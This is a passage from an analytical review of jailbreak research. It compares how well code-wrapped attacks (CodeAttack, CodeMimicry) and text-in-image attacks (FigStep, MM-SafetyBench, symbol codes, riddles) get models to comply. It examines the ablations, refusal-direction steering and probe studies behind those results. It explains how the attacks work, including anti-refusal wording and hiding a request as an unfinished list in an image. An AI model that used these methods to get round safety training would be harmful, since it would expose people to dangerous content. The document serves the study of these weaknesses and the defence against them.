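| GPT-4o | 36% | 94% | 90% |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5 chat | 6% | 94% | 96% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4% | 70% | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20% | 98% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62% | 48% | 96% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44% | 80% | 98% |
| Average | 28.25% | about 85% | 96.25% |

CodeAttack succeeded on three of the 50 requests with GPT-5 chat and on two with Claude Sonnet 4. Developers may have trained these models to refuse harmful requests presented as code, but the other two columns show that any such training did not cover code in general. The models may instead have become better at recognizing CodeAttack's fixed template. Liang and colleagues give a similar reason for the uneven results of fixed-template attacks.

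The fall from 78% to 28.25% is not a clean measure of progress, because the earlier test used ten times as many requests and a different judge. Liang and colleagues judged answers with GPT-5 chat, which was also one of the models under attack, and counted only those it rated 10 out of 10. On 70 requests from HarmBench, another collection of harmful requests, CodeAttack's average success rate was lower, at 19.64%, but its rate against GPT-5 chat was 17.14%, nearly three times its rate against that model on AdvBench.

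The success rate also depends on the version of the attack. *BreakFun* (2025) reports results for three versions of CodeAttack, using the same requests, settings and judge. The three versions succeeded on 30%, 36% and 77% of the requests with GPT-4.1 Mini, and on 28%, 28% and 68% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, none succeeded on more than 9%. A single figure for "CodeAttack" can therefore leave out most of the variation. While choosing attacks for their benchmark, Maple and colleagues also could not always reproduce published success rates.

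CodeMimicry averaged a 96.25% success rate with up to five tries per request, and succeeded 75.5% of the time on the first try. PAIR and AutoDAN-Turbo, two automated attacks in ordinary language, averaged 34.25% and 37% with the same five-try limit and the same model writing their prompts. This suggests that the code format helps, although the prompts also differed in their instructions. FlipAttack, which reverses the text of a request without putting it in a program, averaged 50.75%, well above CodeAttack. Some of the stack's effect on the older models may therefore have come from the reversed words rather than the code around them.

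*Internal Safety Collapse in LLMs and Coding Agents* (2026) reports results for a later group of models on JailbreakBench requests. For comparison, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, measured how often the same or closely related models responded unsafely to plain AdvBench requests.

| Model | Plain requests | CodeAttack | CodeChameleon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.92% | 0.67% | 12.33% |
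| GPT-5.2 | 0.19% | 3.33% | 69.33% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.54% | 7.00% | 71.00% |
| Grok 4.1 | 2.50% | 11.00% | 51.67% |

The plain requests came from a different collection and had a different judge, so small gaps between the first two columns mean little. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, CodeAttack seems to have been no more effective than asking directly. CodeChameleon's results, at least on the other three models, are too high for these differences to explain. The same test gives more recent figures for ArtPrompt than the 2025 study by Yang and colleagues: 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 0.33% on GPT-5.2, 12.67% on Gemini 3 Pro and 11.67% on Grok 4.1. Developers have since released newer models.

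### How much the instructions contribute

CodeMimicry surrounds its unfinished program with instructions, some of which discourage the model from refusing. Liang and colleagues varied these instructions on GPT-4o.

| Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Code with full instructions | 90% |
| Code with the instructions reworded | 72% |
| Code with a short request to complete it | 40% |
| Code alone | 36% |
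| Code with instructions, without the wording against refusal | 32% |

The last three rows differ by at most four successes out of 50 requests, too few to rank them. All three are far below the full version. Without the wording against refusal, the instructions gave no benefit, so more than half of the 90% seems to depend on competing objectives. Such wording also works without code. When Li and colleagues tested 56 jailbreak techniques on recent open models, prompts that suppress refusals were among the most effective.

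The 36% for code alone still needs explaining. Li and colleagues recorded unsafe responses to only 1.73% of plain AdvBench requests with GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. If GPT-4o is similar, putting the request into a program raised the rate from about 2% to 36%, and the instructions raised it from there to 90%. The experiment lacks the fourth combination:

| | No instructions | Full instructions |
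|---|---|---|
| Plain request | about 2% (GPT-4o mini) | not measured |
| Code | 36% | 90% |

If the two effects added up, the missing figure would be about 2 + (90 − 36) = 56%. A figure near 2% would mean the instructions work only in combination with code, while one near 90% would mean the code adds almost nothing once the instructions are in place.

Code alone also changes more than the format of a request, because the programs contain comments in ordinary English that describe what the model should write. When Liang and colleagues automatically removed the comments and similar descriptive text, CodeMimicry's success rate fell from 90% to 20% on GPT-4o, from 96% to 22% on Llama 3.1 70B and from 98% to 26% on Llama 3.3 70B. CodeAttack fell to 8% or less on all three. The deleted text may have caused the models to comply, or the remaining code may no longer have made clear what to write.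 Under either explanation, the attacks relied heavily on natural language, which fits poorly with the idea that they work by being unlike natural language.

Experiments with mathematical notation also suggest that a new notation does little unless the request is recast as a different task. *Exposing LLM Safety Gaps Through Mathematical Encoding* (2026) compares requests converted into mathematical form by fixed rules with requests that another language model reworked into coherent mathematical problems. On HarmBench, unaltered requests succeeded 10.0% of the time, the rule-based versions averaged 11.0%, and the reworked versions averaged 46.3%. The rule-based average covers four models and the reworked average covers eight, but the gap between them is large.

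A code wrapper can make an attack less effective. *Fair ASR* (2026) describes ReCode, an attack that combines a code-style wrapper with small character changes. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, removing the wrapper raised the success rate from 46% to 57%, with a limit of 20 attempts per request. The provider's filter also blocked 15.1% of attempts instead of 40.4%, so the code may have made the prompts easier to spot. On GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the wrapper helped the attack. The researchers do not treat the Claude result as causal evidence, because they did not test a version with neither the wrapper nor the character changes.

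### Requests for harmful programs

Most of the attacks above put a request for advice inside a program. Asking a model to write harmful software changes the request itself, not just its format. Young and Moody (2026), in *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents*, reviewed thirteen collections of prompts and found that the collections mix the two kinds of request in different proportions, so refusal rates measured on them are not comparable. In an unpublished test of thirteen models specialized for code, Young and Moody found that the models refused nearly all requests for harmful information but fewer of the matching requests for working software. The gap ranged from 4.5 to 71.8 percentage points.

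*RMCBench* (2024) reports an average refusal rate of 40.36% when a prompt described malicious software in words, and 11.52% when the prompt included malicious code for the model to complete or translate. This large gap may not be due to format alone, because the second kind of prompt already contains part of the harmful program, so the model has a different task and less to add.

Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) came closer to a matched comparison in *RedCode* and found the opposite. They tested coding agents, which are language models that can run programs as well as write them. They presented each risky operation, such as deleting a sensitive system file, both as code to run and as a description in words. A GPT-4 agent rejected the descriptions less often than the code. Guo and colleagues suggest that the danger is less apparent in a description, which the agent must first turn into a program.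 The two kinds of prompt therefore require different work, but the result shows that refusal was not always weaker for code.

In the same study, models were given the opening line of a function and a detailed description of its purpose, and were asked to write malware from them. GPT-4o refused 19.4% of these prompts and Claude Opus refused 98.9%. The researchers suspect that safety training often covers such formats poorly, but acknowledge that the detail in their prompts may also have contributed to compliance. Claude Opus could write code well, so coding ability alone does not stop a model from refusing requests in this format.

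### Activations during refused and successful attacks

Liang and colleagues also looked for a difference inside the model between code prompts that it refuses and those that it answers. They used a refusal direction, which is a direction in a model's internal activations that tracks, and can be used to change, whether it refuses. At each layer of Llama-3-8B, they recorded the activations at the last token of the prompt and averaged them over three groups of 50 prompts: attacks that the model refused, attacks that succeeded, and harmless code. If μ stands for a group's average, the refusal direction is

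v = (μ_refused − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖

and each group's score is μ · v, which measures how far its average lies along that direction. With invented averages of (4, 3) for refused attacks and (1, −1) for harmless code, the difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v = (0.6, 0.8). Refused attacks then score 4.8 and harmless code −0.2. Successful attacks with an average of (1, 0) would score 0.6, much closer to the harmless code.

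From about the sixteenth of the model's 32 layers, activations for refused attacks formed a separate cluster, while those for successful attacks stayed close to those for harmless code. The researchers then shifted the activations during processing, along the direction that separates refused attacks from successful ones. This made the model refuse attacks that had previously worked, and shifting the opposite way made it complete programs it had refused. They found the same pattern in Llama-3.1-70B, though with only 27 refused attacks. The shifts had the most effect about halfway through each network, around layer 16 in the smaller model and layer 40 in the larger one.

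Part of this result follows from the definitions. The score of the refused group minus that of the harmless group always equals ‖μ_refused − μ_harmless‖, so the refused group must score higher. Only the position of the successful attacks is a finding, and the researchers selected those prompts because the model did not refuse them. We would expect low activity along a refusal direction from any prompt that the model answers.

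The shifting experiment is stronger evidence because it shows that the activations affect whether the model refuses, but it does not show why some attacks leave them low. The model might not recognize the harm in a program, as mismatched generalization predicts, or the instructions against refusal might suppress its response to harm it does recognize. Running the same requests in plain text, with and without those instructions, would help distinguish these explanations. The refused attacks were also harmful requests inside programs, so in both Llama models refusal carried over to code at least some of the time.

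## Harmful requests written inside images

A code wrapper reaches the model as text, usually with the words of the request intact as ordinary tokens, whereas a typographic image contains no text tokens. The language model instead receives vectors made from patches of the image, which are divided without regard to where the letters are. These vectors may not resemble the ones the model uses for the same words when they are typed.

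Models learn to interpret image patches that contain text from training images with writing in them, and they may capture the meaning of a phrase without being able to transcribe it. *Seeing the Threat* (2025) reports that LLaVA could not accurately transcribe the words in attack images. But when the researchers looked for words that matched the model's image vectors, they found relevant ones, such as "method" and "illegal". That meaning could in principle trigger a refusal, but safety training on typed requests does not ensure one, since image and text tokens can differ greatly in a model's early layers.

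### FigStep

*FigStep* (Gong, Ran and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that puts the harmful request in an image. The attacker rewrites the request as the heading of a numbered list and leaves the items empty. A neutral typed prompt, the same for every request, asks the model to fill in the list. For a request about bread, only the image would mention bread. The attack combines a change of format with completion framing.

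To test FigStep, Gong and colleagues used GPT-4 to write SafeBench, a set of 500 questions based on the usage policies of OpenAI and Meta, with 50 on each of ten topics. They sent the questions to six open vision-language models, both as plain text and through FigStep. They scored the responses by hand and counted an attack as successful if any of five tries produced a prohibited answer.

| Model (language model inside it) | Plain question | FigStep | Gain in points |
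|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 1.5 7B) | 57.4% | 84.0% | 26.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 (Vicuna 1.5 13B) | 45.4% | 88.2% | 42.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2 Chat 7B) | 23.8% | 82.6% | 58.8 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 7B) | 50.6% | 68.0% | 17.4 |
| MiniGPT-4 (Vicuna 13B) | 83.4% | 85.2% | 1.8 |
| CogVLM (Vicuna 1.5 7B) | 8.2% | 87.0% | 78.8 |
| Average | 44.8% | 82.5% | 37.7 |

The gains vary much more than the final success rates. MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 13B already answered 83.4% of the plain questions, so no attack could have added more than 16.6 points. The version with Vicuna 7B answered fewer of them and so could have gained more, but many of its responses to FigStep were meaningless or made up.

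The choice of topics also raised the plain-text rates. Three of the ten topics are legal, financial and medical advice, with questions such as whether a headache is a sign of a brain tumor. MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 answered 67.33% of these questions in plain text, compared with 5.14% of the questions on the other seven topics. FigStep raised the rates to 96% for the three advice topics and 76.86% for the other seven. The gain was about 72 points on the seven topics where the model usually withheld an answer, compared with 58.8 points across all ten.

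Gong and colleagues also compared FigStep with other attacks on this model, using 150 questions about illegal activity, hate speech and malware that the model had never answered in plain text. FigStep succeeded on 69% of them, compared with 43% for the best of five text-based attacks, which hides the request in layers of fiction.

Many of the further experiments used a subset of 50 questions and three models: the larger LLaVA, MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, and CogVLM. A single try succeeded 82% of the time on LLaVA and about 60% of the time on the other two. If each try had an independent 60% chance of success, five tries would succeed at least once on 1 − 0.4⁵ = 99% of the questions. The measured rates after five tries were 90% for MiniGPT-4 and 82% for CogVLM, so the attack must have been less likely to work on some questions than on others.

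An automated judge found lower attack success rates for FigStep than the human reviewers did, at 72% on LLaVA, 72% on MiniGPT-4 and 64% on CogVLM. It also found lower rates for the plain questions, at 18%, 12% and 8%, so the large gap between FigStep and the plain questions does not depend on hand scoring. In one disputed case, the model explained how to draft a contract. The reviewers counted this as a violation because legal advice was a prohibited topic, but the judge did not.

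FigStep had a smaller effect on two commercial models, raising the success rate from 18% to 34% on GPT-4V and from 28% to 48% on GPT-4o. Gong and colleagues attribute the lower rate on GPT-4V to a tool that OpenAI used to detect harmful text in images.

### Separating the image from the unfinished list

Gong and colleagues attribute FigStep's success to visual inputs being "only semantically but not safely aligned" with text, meaning that the model can interpret the words in an image but its safety training does not cover them. Their ablation, an experiment that removes or changes parts of the attack, can be used to test this claim. The table gives success rates on the 50 questions.

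| Form of the request | Typed instruction | LLaVA | MiniGPT-4 | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typed question | None | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| Typed unfinished list | None | 16% | 28% | 0% |
| Typed unfinished list | Fill in the list | 60% | 30% | 0% |
| Question in an image | Answer the question | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| Unfinished list in an image | None | 4% | 34% | 0% |
| Unfinished list in an image | Fill in the list (FigStep) | 92% | 90% | 82% |

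Putting the question in an image did not make it an effective attack. The success rate fell from 32% to zero on LLaVA and from 10% to 4% on CogVLM. It rose on MiniGPT-4, but only by four questions out of 50, which could easily be chance. Completion framing in plain text nearly doubled the success rate on LLaVA, but it was also far less effective than the full attack.

The two changes had a much larger effect together than their separate effects would suggest. If the effects were additive, the rate for FigStep on LLaVA would be 32 + (0 − 32) + (60 − 32) = 28%, but the measured rate was 92%. For MiniGPT-4, the same sum gives 38%, but the measured rate was 90%. The CodeMimicry experiments did not include the test needed to detect such an interaction.

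These results suggest that the models had some safeguards for words in images. LLaVA could evidently read typographic images, since it filled in most of the lists, so without safeguards it should have answered at least some of the questions it received as images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) reports that ten later open models refused 61% to 100% of harmful texts in images that came with a neutral query.

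However, LLaVA's result of zero does not prove that it refused. Gong and colleagues suggest that a direct question is more likely to trigger the model's safety training, but they do not report how many of the 50 responses were refusals. LLaVA may have described the image or given an answer too brief to be harmful. The instruction for the list asked for substantial detail on each item, while the instruction for the question asked only for an answer. Longer answers give a reviewer more to object to, so asking for equally long answers to the questions in images would have separated the effect of length from that of completion framing.

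The ablation supports a narrower claim, that the format of the request mattered once the prompt asked the model to complete something. With the unfinished list and the instruction to complete it held nearly constant, moving the list from text to an image raised the success rate from 60% to 92% on LLaVA and from 30% to 90% on MiniGPT-4. These differences, 16 and 30 questions out of 50, are too large to be plausible as chance.

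The MiniGPT-4 result also rules out the explanation that training on images weakened the refusals the language model had learned earlier. Such training can have that effect, but MiniGPT-4's developers trained only the connector and left Llama 2 unchanged. With the same weights, Llama 2 completed far more of the harmful lists when they arrived as image patches.

The typed instruction may have helped the model understand the task as well as making it less likely to refuse. Without it, the image of the list succeeded only 4% of the time on LLaVA and never on CogVLM. Gong and colleagues think the models did not understand what the user wanted. A picture of a heading and some empty list items is not obviously a request, and a model that just describes the picture has neither refused nor complied.

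*From LLMs to MLLMs* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2024), a survey of jailbreaks, lists FigStep under mismatched generalization. The comparison between typed lists and lists in images supports this, but the weak results for questions in images suggest that competing objectives also contributed.

### When a model misunderstands the question

CogVLM has the largest gain in the main results and the lowest success rate on plain questions, at 8.2%. Gong and colleagues read its responses and found that it seldom refused. It usually failed to understand the question, and it often replied that the image did not contain the information, although they had not sent an image. They counted these replies as harmless, so the low rate is not evidence of refusal.

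FigStep gave CogVLM an image, a kind of input it could handle, so much of the model's 78.8-point gain may reflect better understanding. Excluding CogVLM lowers the average gain from 37.7 points to 29.5 across the other five models. The same problem affects CogVLM's zeros for typed lists in the ablation, so its jump from 0% to 82% is poor evidence that images weaken refusal. The 82% does show that CogVLM refused few of the harmful lists once it understood what to do.

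Misunderstanding similarly lowered the FigStep rate of MiniGPT-4 with Vicuna 7B. This model misunderstood requests in the image condition, so the experiment probably understated its tendency to comply.

### MM-SafetyBench

*MM-SafetyBench* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2023), another benchmark from the same month, tests pictures of harmful things and written words separately and together. It takes 1,680 questions in 13 categories and moves only the key phrase of each into an image. For "List the steps to bake bread", the image would show bread, the word "bread", or both, and the typed prompt would ask for the steps to make the product in the image. Three images per question give 5,040 image-prompt pairs. Liu and colleagues tested 12 models on them and had GPT-4 judge the responses.

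On the smaller LLaVA-1.5, the average success rate was 41.01% for typed questions, 45.37% with a generated picture, 71.52% with the written phrase and 72.14% with both. Five categories, which cover politics and professional advice, had rates of at least 79% even for typed questions. In the other eight, the average rate was 11% for typed questions, 16% with a picture and 55% with the written phrase. Liu and colleagues suggest that the written phrase is more effective than the picture because it corresponds more directly to the harmful question.

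They also provide a partial check on FigStep's ablation. The typed lists there came with no image, so the higher success rate for lists in images could have been due to the mere presence of an image. Liu and colleagues paired typed questions with unrelated photographs and found success rates of 5.1% for illegal activity and 2.3% for hate speech. Without an image, the rates were 5.25% and 3.78%, although those came from a larger set of questions. An unrelated image did not appear to make LLaVA more compliant, at least for direct questions.

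MM-SafetyBench also reports a refusal rate. Liu and colleagues found that some models seemed safe only because they misread the writing or described the image when asked for advice. They cite IDEFICS, which avoided harm by producing irrelevant text. None of the models combined a low attack success rate with a high refusal rate.

A warning in the prompt sometimes restored safe behavior. On a smaller version of the benchmark, telling LLaVA to refuse harmful questions cut the attack success rate from 77.33% to 15.68%. This suggests that the model could often recognize a harmful request even when part of it was in an image, although it may also have begun to refuse harmless ones. Gong and colleagues tested a similar warning against FigStep, telling the model to check the image for harmful text. The success rate fell from 90% to 80% on MiniGPT-4 and from 82% to 64% on CogVLM, but stayed at 92%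 on the larger LLaVA. It is unclear why LLaVA responded differently in the two tests, because both the wording of the warnings and the form of the attacks differed.

### The embedding plot

For further evidence that safety training does not cover visual inputs, Gong and colleagues compared how the models represent harmful and harmless requests. They took the 150 questions on illegal activity, hate speech and malware, and had GPT-4 write 150 harmless questions on related subjects. They presented each question as a typed question, as a typed list with instructions and as a FigStep image. For each prompt, they recorded the vector of activations in the model's last layer, called an embedding, and used t-SNE to plot the embeddings in two dimensions.

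In the plots for MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, harmful and harmless requests formed separate groups when typed but overlapped when sent as images. Gong and colleagues concluded that converting images into embeddings bypasses the safety constraints the model learned for text.

The two versions of the paper differ on CogVLM. The extended version says CogVLM's harmful and harmless requests overlapped in every format, while the conference version by Gong, Ran and colleagues (2025) says CogVLM followed the same pattern as MiniGPT-4. If the extended version is right, overlap does not predict whether an attack succeeds, because CogVLM's success rate was 82% for FigStep but at most 10% for the typed prompts.

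Overlap in such a plot is weak evidence in any case. T-SNE arranges points so that those that are close together in the original space tend to stay close on the page. It does not look for the difference between harmful and harmless requests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each embedding has 1,000 coordinates. In 999 of them, the values vary at random with a variance of 1. In the last, every harmful request has the value 3 and every harmless one has −3. The average squared distance between two requests is:

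- within a group: 999 × 2 = 1,998
- between the groups: 1,998 + 6² = 2,034

The difference of 36 is small compared with the random variation in these distances, which has a standard deviation of about 89. A request's nearest neighbours would therefore come from both groups, and a plot based on distances could mix the two groups completely. But a classifier that checked only the last coordinate would separate them without error.

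This happens with real data too. In *Sentence Ambiguity, Grammaticality and Complexity Probes*, Bhattacharya, Zouhar and Bojar (2022) show t-SNE plots of sentence embeddings with no visible groups, even though a classifier could tell the two kinds of sentence apart with high accuracy. They recommend training a classifier before relying on a plot. In *T-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, Yang, Chen and Corander (2021) also found that t-SNE can hide groups clearly present in the data. It can make the opposite error as well. *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) proves that weakly separated data can produce a plot with sharply separated groups.

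Using the last layer is also a problem because activations there largely reflect what the model is about to write. Harmful and harmless lists may look alike in that layer simply because the model is about to fill in both. The overlap could therefore result from the model's compliance rather than cause it, as with the refusal direction in the code experiments.

Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025) later measured the separation more directly in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's activations. They compared prompts that included an image with versions that replaced the image with a written caption. In the middle layers of LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4, probes distinguished safe from unsafe requests with about 90% accuracy for the text versions and about 65% for the image versions. A probe trained on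 text misclassified about 70% of the unsafe image requests as safe. These results support Gong and colleagues' explanation, though the images were not limited to written text.

In *Spot Risks Before Speaking! Unraveling Safety Attention Heads in Large Vision-Language Models*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate probe on each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. Probes on more than half of the heads distinguished harmful requests from MM-SafetyBench from harmless ones with over 80% accuracy. A model can therefore contain information about harm and still give harmful answers.

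*HiddenDetect* (Jiang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) measured how closely a model's activations matched words associated with refusal, such as "sorry". Harmful requests usually scored higher than harmless ones, but less often when they were written in FigStep images than when the same requests were given as text. For LLaVA-1.6, the probability that a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one was 0.976 for text and 0.846 for images, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. For CogVLM, it was 0.962 and 0.823. In LLaVA, the scores of harmful and harmless requests differed most around layers 22 to 24. In the last layer, which Gong and colleagues plotted, many harmful requests scored lower than harmless ones.

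The image scores may be too high, because the harmless images came from a general benchmark and mostly did not look like FigStep's lists. A detector could have responded to the format as well as the harm. The harmless text prompts were better matched, since half had a step-by-step structure like FigStep's. Gong and colleagues had already made harmless lists in the same image format for their plot, but did not report training a classifier on them.

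## The same request as text and as image in recent models

The FigStep results were hard to interpret partly because the models often misunderstood the task. Newer models have much less trouble reading text in images. *Reading ≠ Seeing* (2026) reports that leading vision-language models transcribe printed text almost perfectly, although they identify font styles little better than chance. Tests on these models should therefore give clearer evidence about refusal.

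### What a matched comparison can control

A matched comparison uses the same requests, judge and number of attempts for text and images, so differences in these can't explain why one format succeeded more often.

Other differences between the text and image versions could change the success rate even if the model's safety training worked equally well in both formats. One version may be harder to understand, and a model that misreads a harmful request may fail to answer it even though it wouldn't have refused. The typed instructions can't be identical, because the model has to be told what to do with an image. A provider may also run filters that check typed text but not images.

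### Codes, substitutions and riddles

In *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) tested six models on HarmBench requests. They disguised the requests in four ways and compared each image version with a text version.

In the symbol code, each word of the request has its own symbol. For a request to bake bread, a blue triangle might stand for "bake" and a red circle for "bread". One image shows the symbols in order, and another is a dictionary that also contains some words the request doesn't use. The text version uses made-up words instead of symbols, along with a typed dictionary. Both versions include an instruction for the model to decode the sentence and carry it out.

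In the other three tests, the request is typed with placeholders for its most revealing words, and the model has to infer what they mean. One test uses computer-generated scenes in which an everyday object replaces the intended one, such as a banana sticking out of a toaster. Another uses pictures of items such as book covers and signs, on which a harmless word replaces the original. These two tests share a text version, with sentences such as "She sliced the banana and made toast." In the last test, each placeholder is the answer to a riddle of the form "grapes are to wine as flour is to ...", which is either typed or drawn.

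Three language models classified each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The final score was the majority verdict, or the lowest score if there was no majority. All three judges agreed on 84.3% of the 3,975 responses, and only 24 of the 624 disagreements were between refusal and full compliance. Two of the judges, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, were also among the attacked models.

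The table gives success rates in percent, with text first and images second. A success is at least one fully compliant answer in five tries, except in the riddle test.

| Model | Symbol code | Replaced object | Replaced word | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7 / 40.9 | 8.1 / 4.1 | 8.1 / 12.9 | 39.6 / 13.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3 / 97.5 | 58.8 / 52.0 | 58.8 / 32.8 | 67.9 / 52.2 |
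| GPT-5.2 | 5.7 / 8.2 | 16.9 / 11.5 | 16.9 / 14.4 | 24.5 / 13.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8 / 86.2 | 29.5 / 35.6 | 29.5 / 51.5 | 51.6 / 29.6 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9 / 87.4 | 39.0 / 41.1 | 39.0 / 58.1 | 62.3 / 38.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1 / 14.5 | 19.0 / 45.6 | 19.0 / 48.6 | not tested / 6.3 |

For the riddles, a request counted as broken if any combination of candidate riddles worked. With three candidates for each of up to four hidden words, a request could have up to 3⁴ = 81 combinations, so these rates are not comparable with the other columns. According to an appendix, partial answers also counted as successes in the replaced-word test. If the shared text version was scored by the stricter rule, the comparison would favor the images.

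The clearest difference is for the symbol code on Claude Haiku 4.5, where the attack succeeded on 65 of 159 requests as images and 17 as text. On a single try, the success rates were 15.1% and 4.4%. Nearly half of the 48 additional successes came from cybercrime requests, where the image version succeeded on 24 of 33 and the text version on two. On misinformation requests, each version succeeded on nine of 27.

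The same test showed little difference on most of the other models. The code succeeded on 13 requests as images and nine as text with GPT-5.2, and on 23 as images and 24 as text with Gemini 3.1 Pro. If the two GPT-5.2 results are treated as independent samples, the difference between them is smaller than its standard error of nearly three percentage points. Eleven of the 13 GPT-5.2 successes with images were on misinformation.

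In 23 comparisons by Azulay and colleagues, images succeeded more often than text in 11, and text succeeded more often in 12. Images had a clear advantage on some models and tests, but text riddles beat visual riddles on all five models tested on both. The researchers conclude that there is a "cross-modality alignment gap", meaning that safety training on text does not automatically extend to the same harmful intent in images. If this were a general weakness, images should usually succeed more often than text, which they did not do in these comparisons.

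The text and image versions of the substitution tests are also only loosely matched. A generated image of a scene and a few sentences about it give different clues, so one may make the missing word easier to guess. The two versions of the symbol code match much more closely, because each includes a complete dictionary and requires no guessing.

### Refusal and misunderstanding

Azulay and colleagues also report how the judges classified each response, which separates refusals from misunderstandings. The last column below gives refusals as a share of the responses that were not misunderstandings.

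| Model and test | Format | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly or fully complied | Refused, excluding misunderstandings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, code | Text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 4.2% | 96% |
| | Images | 45.8% | 37.2% | 17.0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, code | Text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 65.0% | 34% |
| | Images | 20.3% | 12.8% | 66.9% | 23% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, riddle | Text | 37.9% | 37.1% | 25.0% | 60% |
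| | Images | 25.8% | 67.8% | 6.4% | 80% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B, riddle | Text | 27.1% | 38.1% | 34.8% | 44% |
| | Images | 12.4% | 70.4% | 17.2% | 42% |

The success rates for the symbol code understate the difference in refusal between text and images. Claude often misread the images, but when it understood them, it refused less often than with text. Qwen3-VL-32B complied almost equally often in both formats because it refused the images less often but misread them more often.

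The typed riddles did better mainly because models misunderstood the drawn ones more often. Azulay and colleagues explain that drawn riddles are more abstract and leave more room for interpretation. When misunderstandings are excluded, Qwen3-VL-235B refused about equally often in both formats, and Claude refused the drawn riddles more often than the typed ones. This correction is imperfect, since a model can refuse a strange prompt without understanding it. Still, the same Claude model appears to have refused images less often than text in one test and more often in another, which does not fit a uniform weakness in how it handles images.

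Claude may strongly resist the typed code because Anthropic trained it to refuse codes made of substituted words, a familiar kind of text jailbreak. Its lower refusal rate for symbols would then mean that this training did not fully extend to a new disguise. Testing a typed code that was probably absent from the model's training data would help show whether the image itself matters.

### Older image attacks on newer models

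Azulay and colleagues also reran FigStep, an attack published in 2023 that puts a harmful request into an image as an unfinished list. With five tries, it succeeded on 45.9% of the requests with Claude Haiku 4.5, more than any of the new attacks did on that model. It succeeded on 49.1% with Qwen3-VL-235B, but on only 3.8% with GPT-5.2. The rates for the other three models were between 10% and 12%.

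The rerun did not include a typed version of the unfinished list, so it does not show how much the image contributed. Claude Haiku 4.5 might complete many of the lists when they are typed, as LLaVA did.

In MM-SafetyBench's 2023 tests on LLaVA, an image of a written phrase was much more effective than a generated picture of the same thing. When the benchmark was rerun on six newer models, the generated pictures were more effective on all of them. Pictures succeeded 56.3% of the time and written phrases 37.7% on Qwen3-VL-32B, compared with 6.3% and 5.0% on Claude Haiku 4.5. Developers may have included more typographic images than ordinary pictures in their safety data, or the newer models may have become better at working out what a picture stands for. The tests also used different requests, which may have contributed to the reversal.

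### Typed jailbreaks rendered as images

In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg (2026) printed the whole text of each prompt in black on a white image, without symbols or riddles, which are unusual in any format. They sent 1,000 prompts from SALAD-Bench, a large safety benchmark, to four models as typed text and as images in twelve font sizes. Each image came with a neutral typed instruction to follow the text in it.

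| Model | 6-pixel font | 10-pixel font | 20-pixel font | Typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.3% | 6.4% | 7.7% | 35.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.2% | 21.6% | 16.4% | 46.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 15.0% | 73.5% | 73.8% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 23.9% | 43.1% | 48.2% | 48.9% |

The attacks succeeded far less often as images than as text on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whereas a general weakness to images would predict the opposite. Balakrishnan and colleagues describe the rates for the other two models, Qwen3-VL and Mistral, as comparable across formats. That is accurate for Qwen3-VL, but Mistral's 11-point gap is too large to be chance with 1,000 prompts.

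The measurements vary from run to run. In a second set of tests with the same 20-pixel font, the success rate was 6.0% instead of 7.7% on GPT-4o and 43.4% instead of 48.2% on Qwen3-VL. Variation of this size does not affect the large gaps on GPT-4o and Claude.

The prompts were already jailbreaks developed for typed text, which complicates the comparison because printing them in an image could weaken the attack itself. Of the 1,000 prompts, 58% used jailbreak wording, 23% contained strings from GCG, and the rest came from two other automated attacks, TAP and GPTFuzz. Weakening is most likely for GCG, which searches for particular sequences of text tokens. On GPT-4o, the GCG prompts succeeded 76.4% of the time as text and 4.9% as images.

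Leaving out the GCG prompts narrows the gap but does not remove it. The average rate for the other three kinds of prompt, weighted by their numbers, is about 23% for text and 8% for images on GPT-4o, and 43% and 20% on Claude. The rate was also lower for images within each kind of prompt. Balakrishnan and colleagues did not test plain harmful requests, so the results are weaker evidence about those.

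In a Cisco blog post about the study, Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues attribute the low attack success rates for images on GPT-4o and Claude to strong safety filtering. They had turned off the provider's separate safeguards, so any filtering would have to come from the models themselves. But the judge, GPT-4o, recorded only whether a response contained anything useful for the harmful purpose, so a response that described the image would count as a failed attack, just as a refusal would.

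Developers also train models to resist prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or document divert the model from its task. This training could make a model less likely to follow any instructions in an image, even when the user asks it to. Sending harmless tasks as text and as images would test this explanation. If GPT-4o also failed to follow harmless instructions in images, its low attack success rate would not be evidence that it detected harmful requests.

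### Legibility and embedding distance

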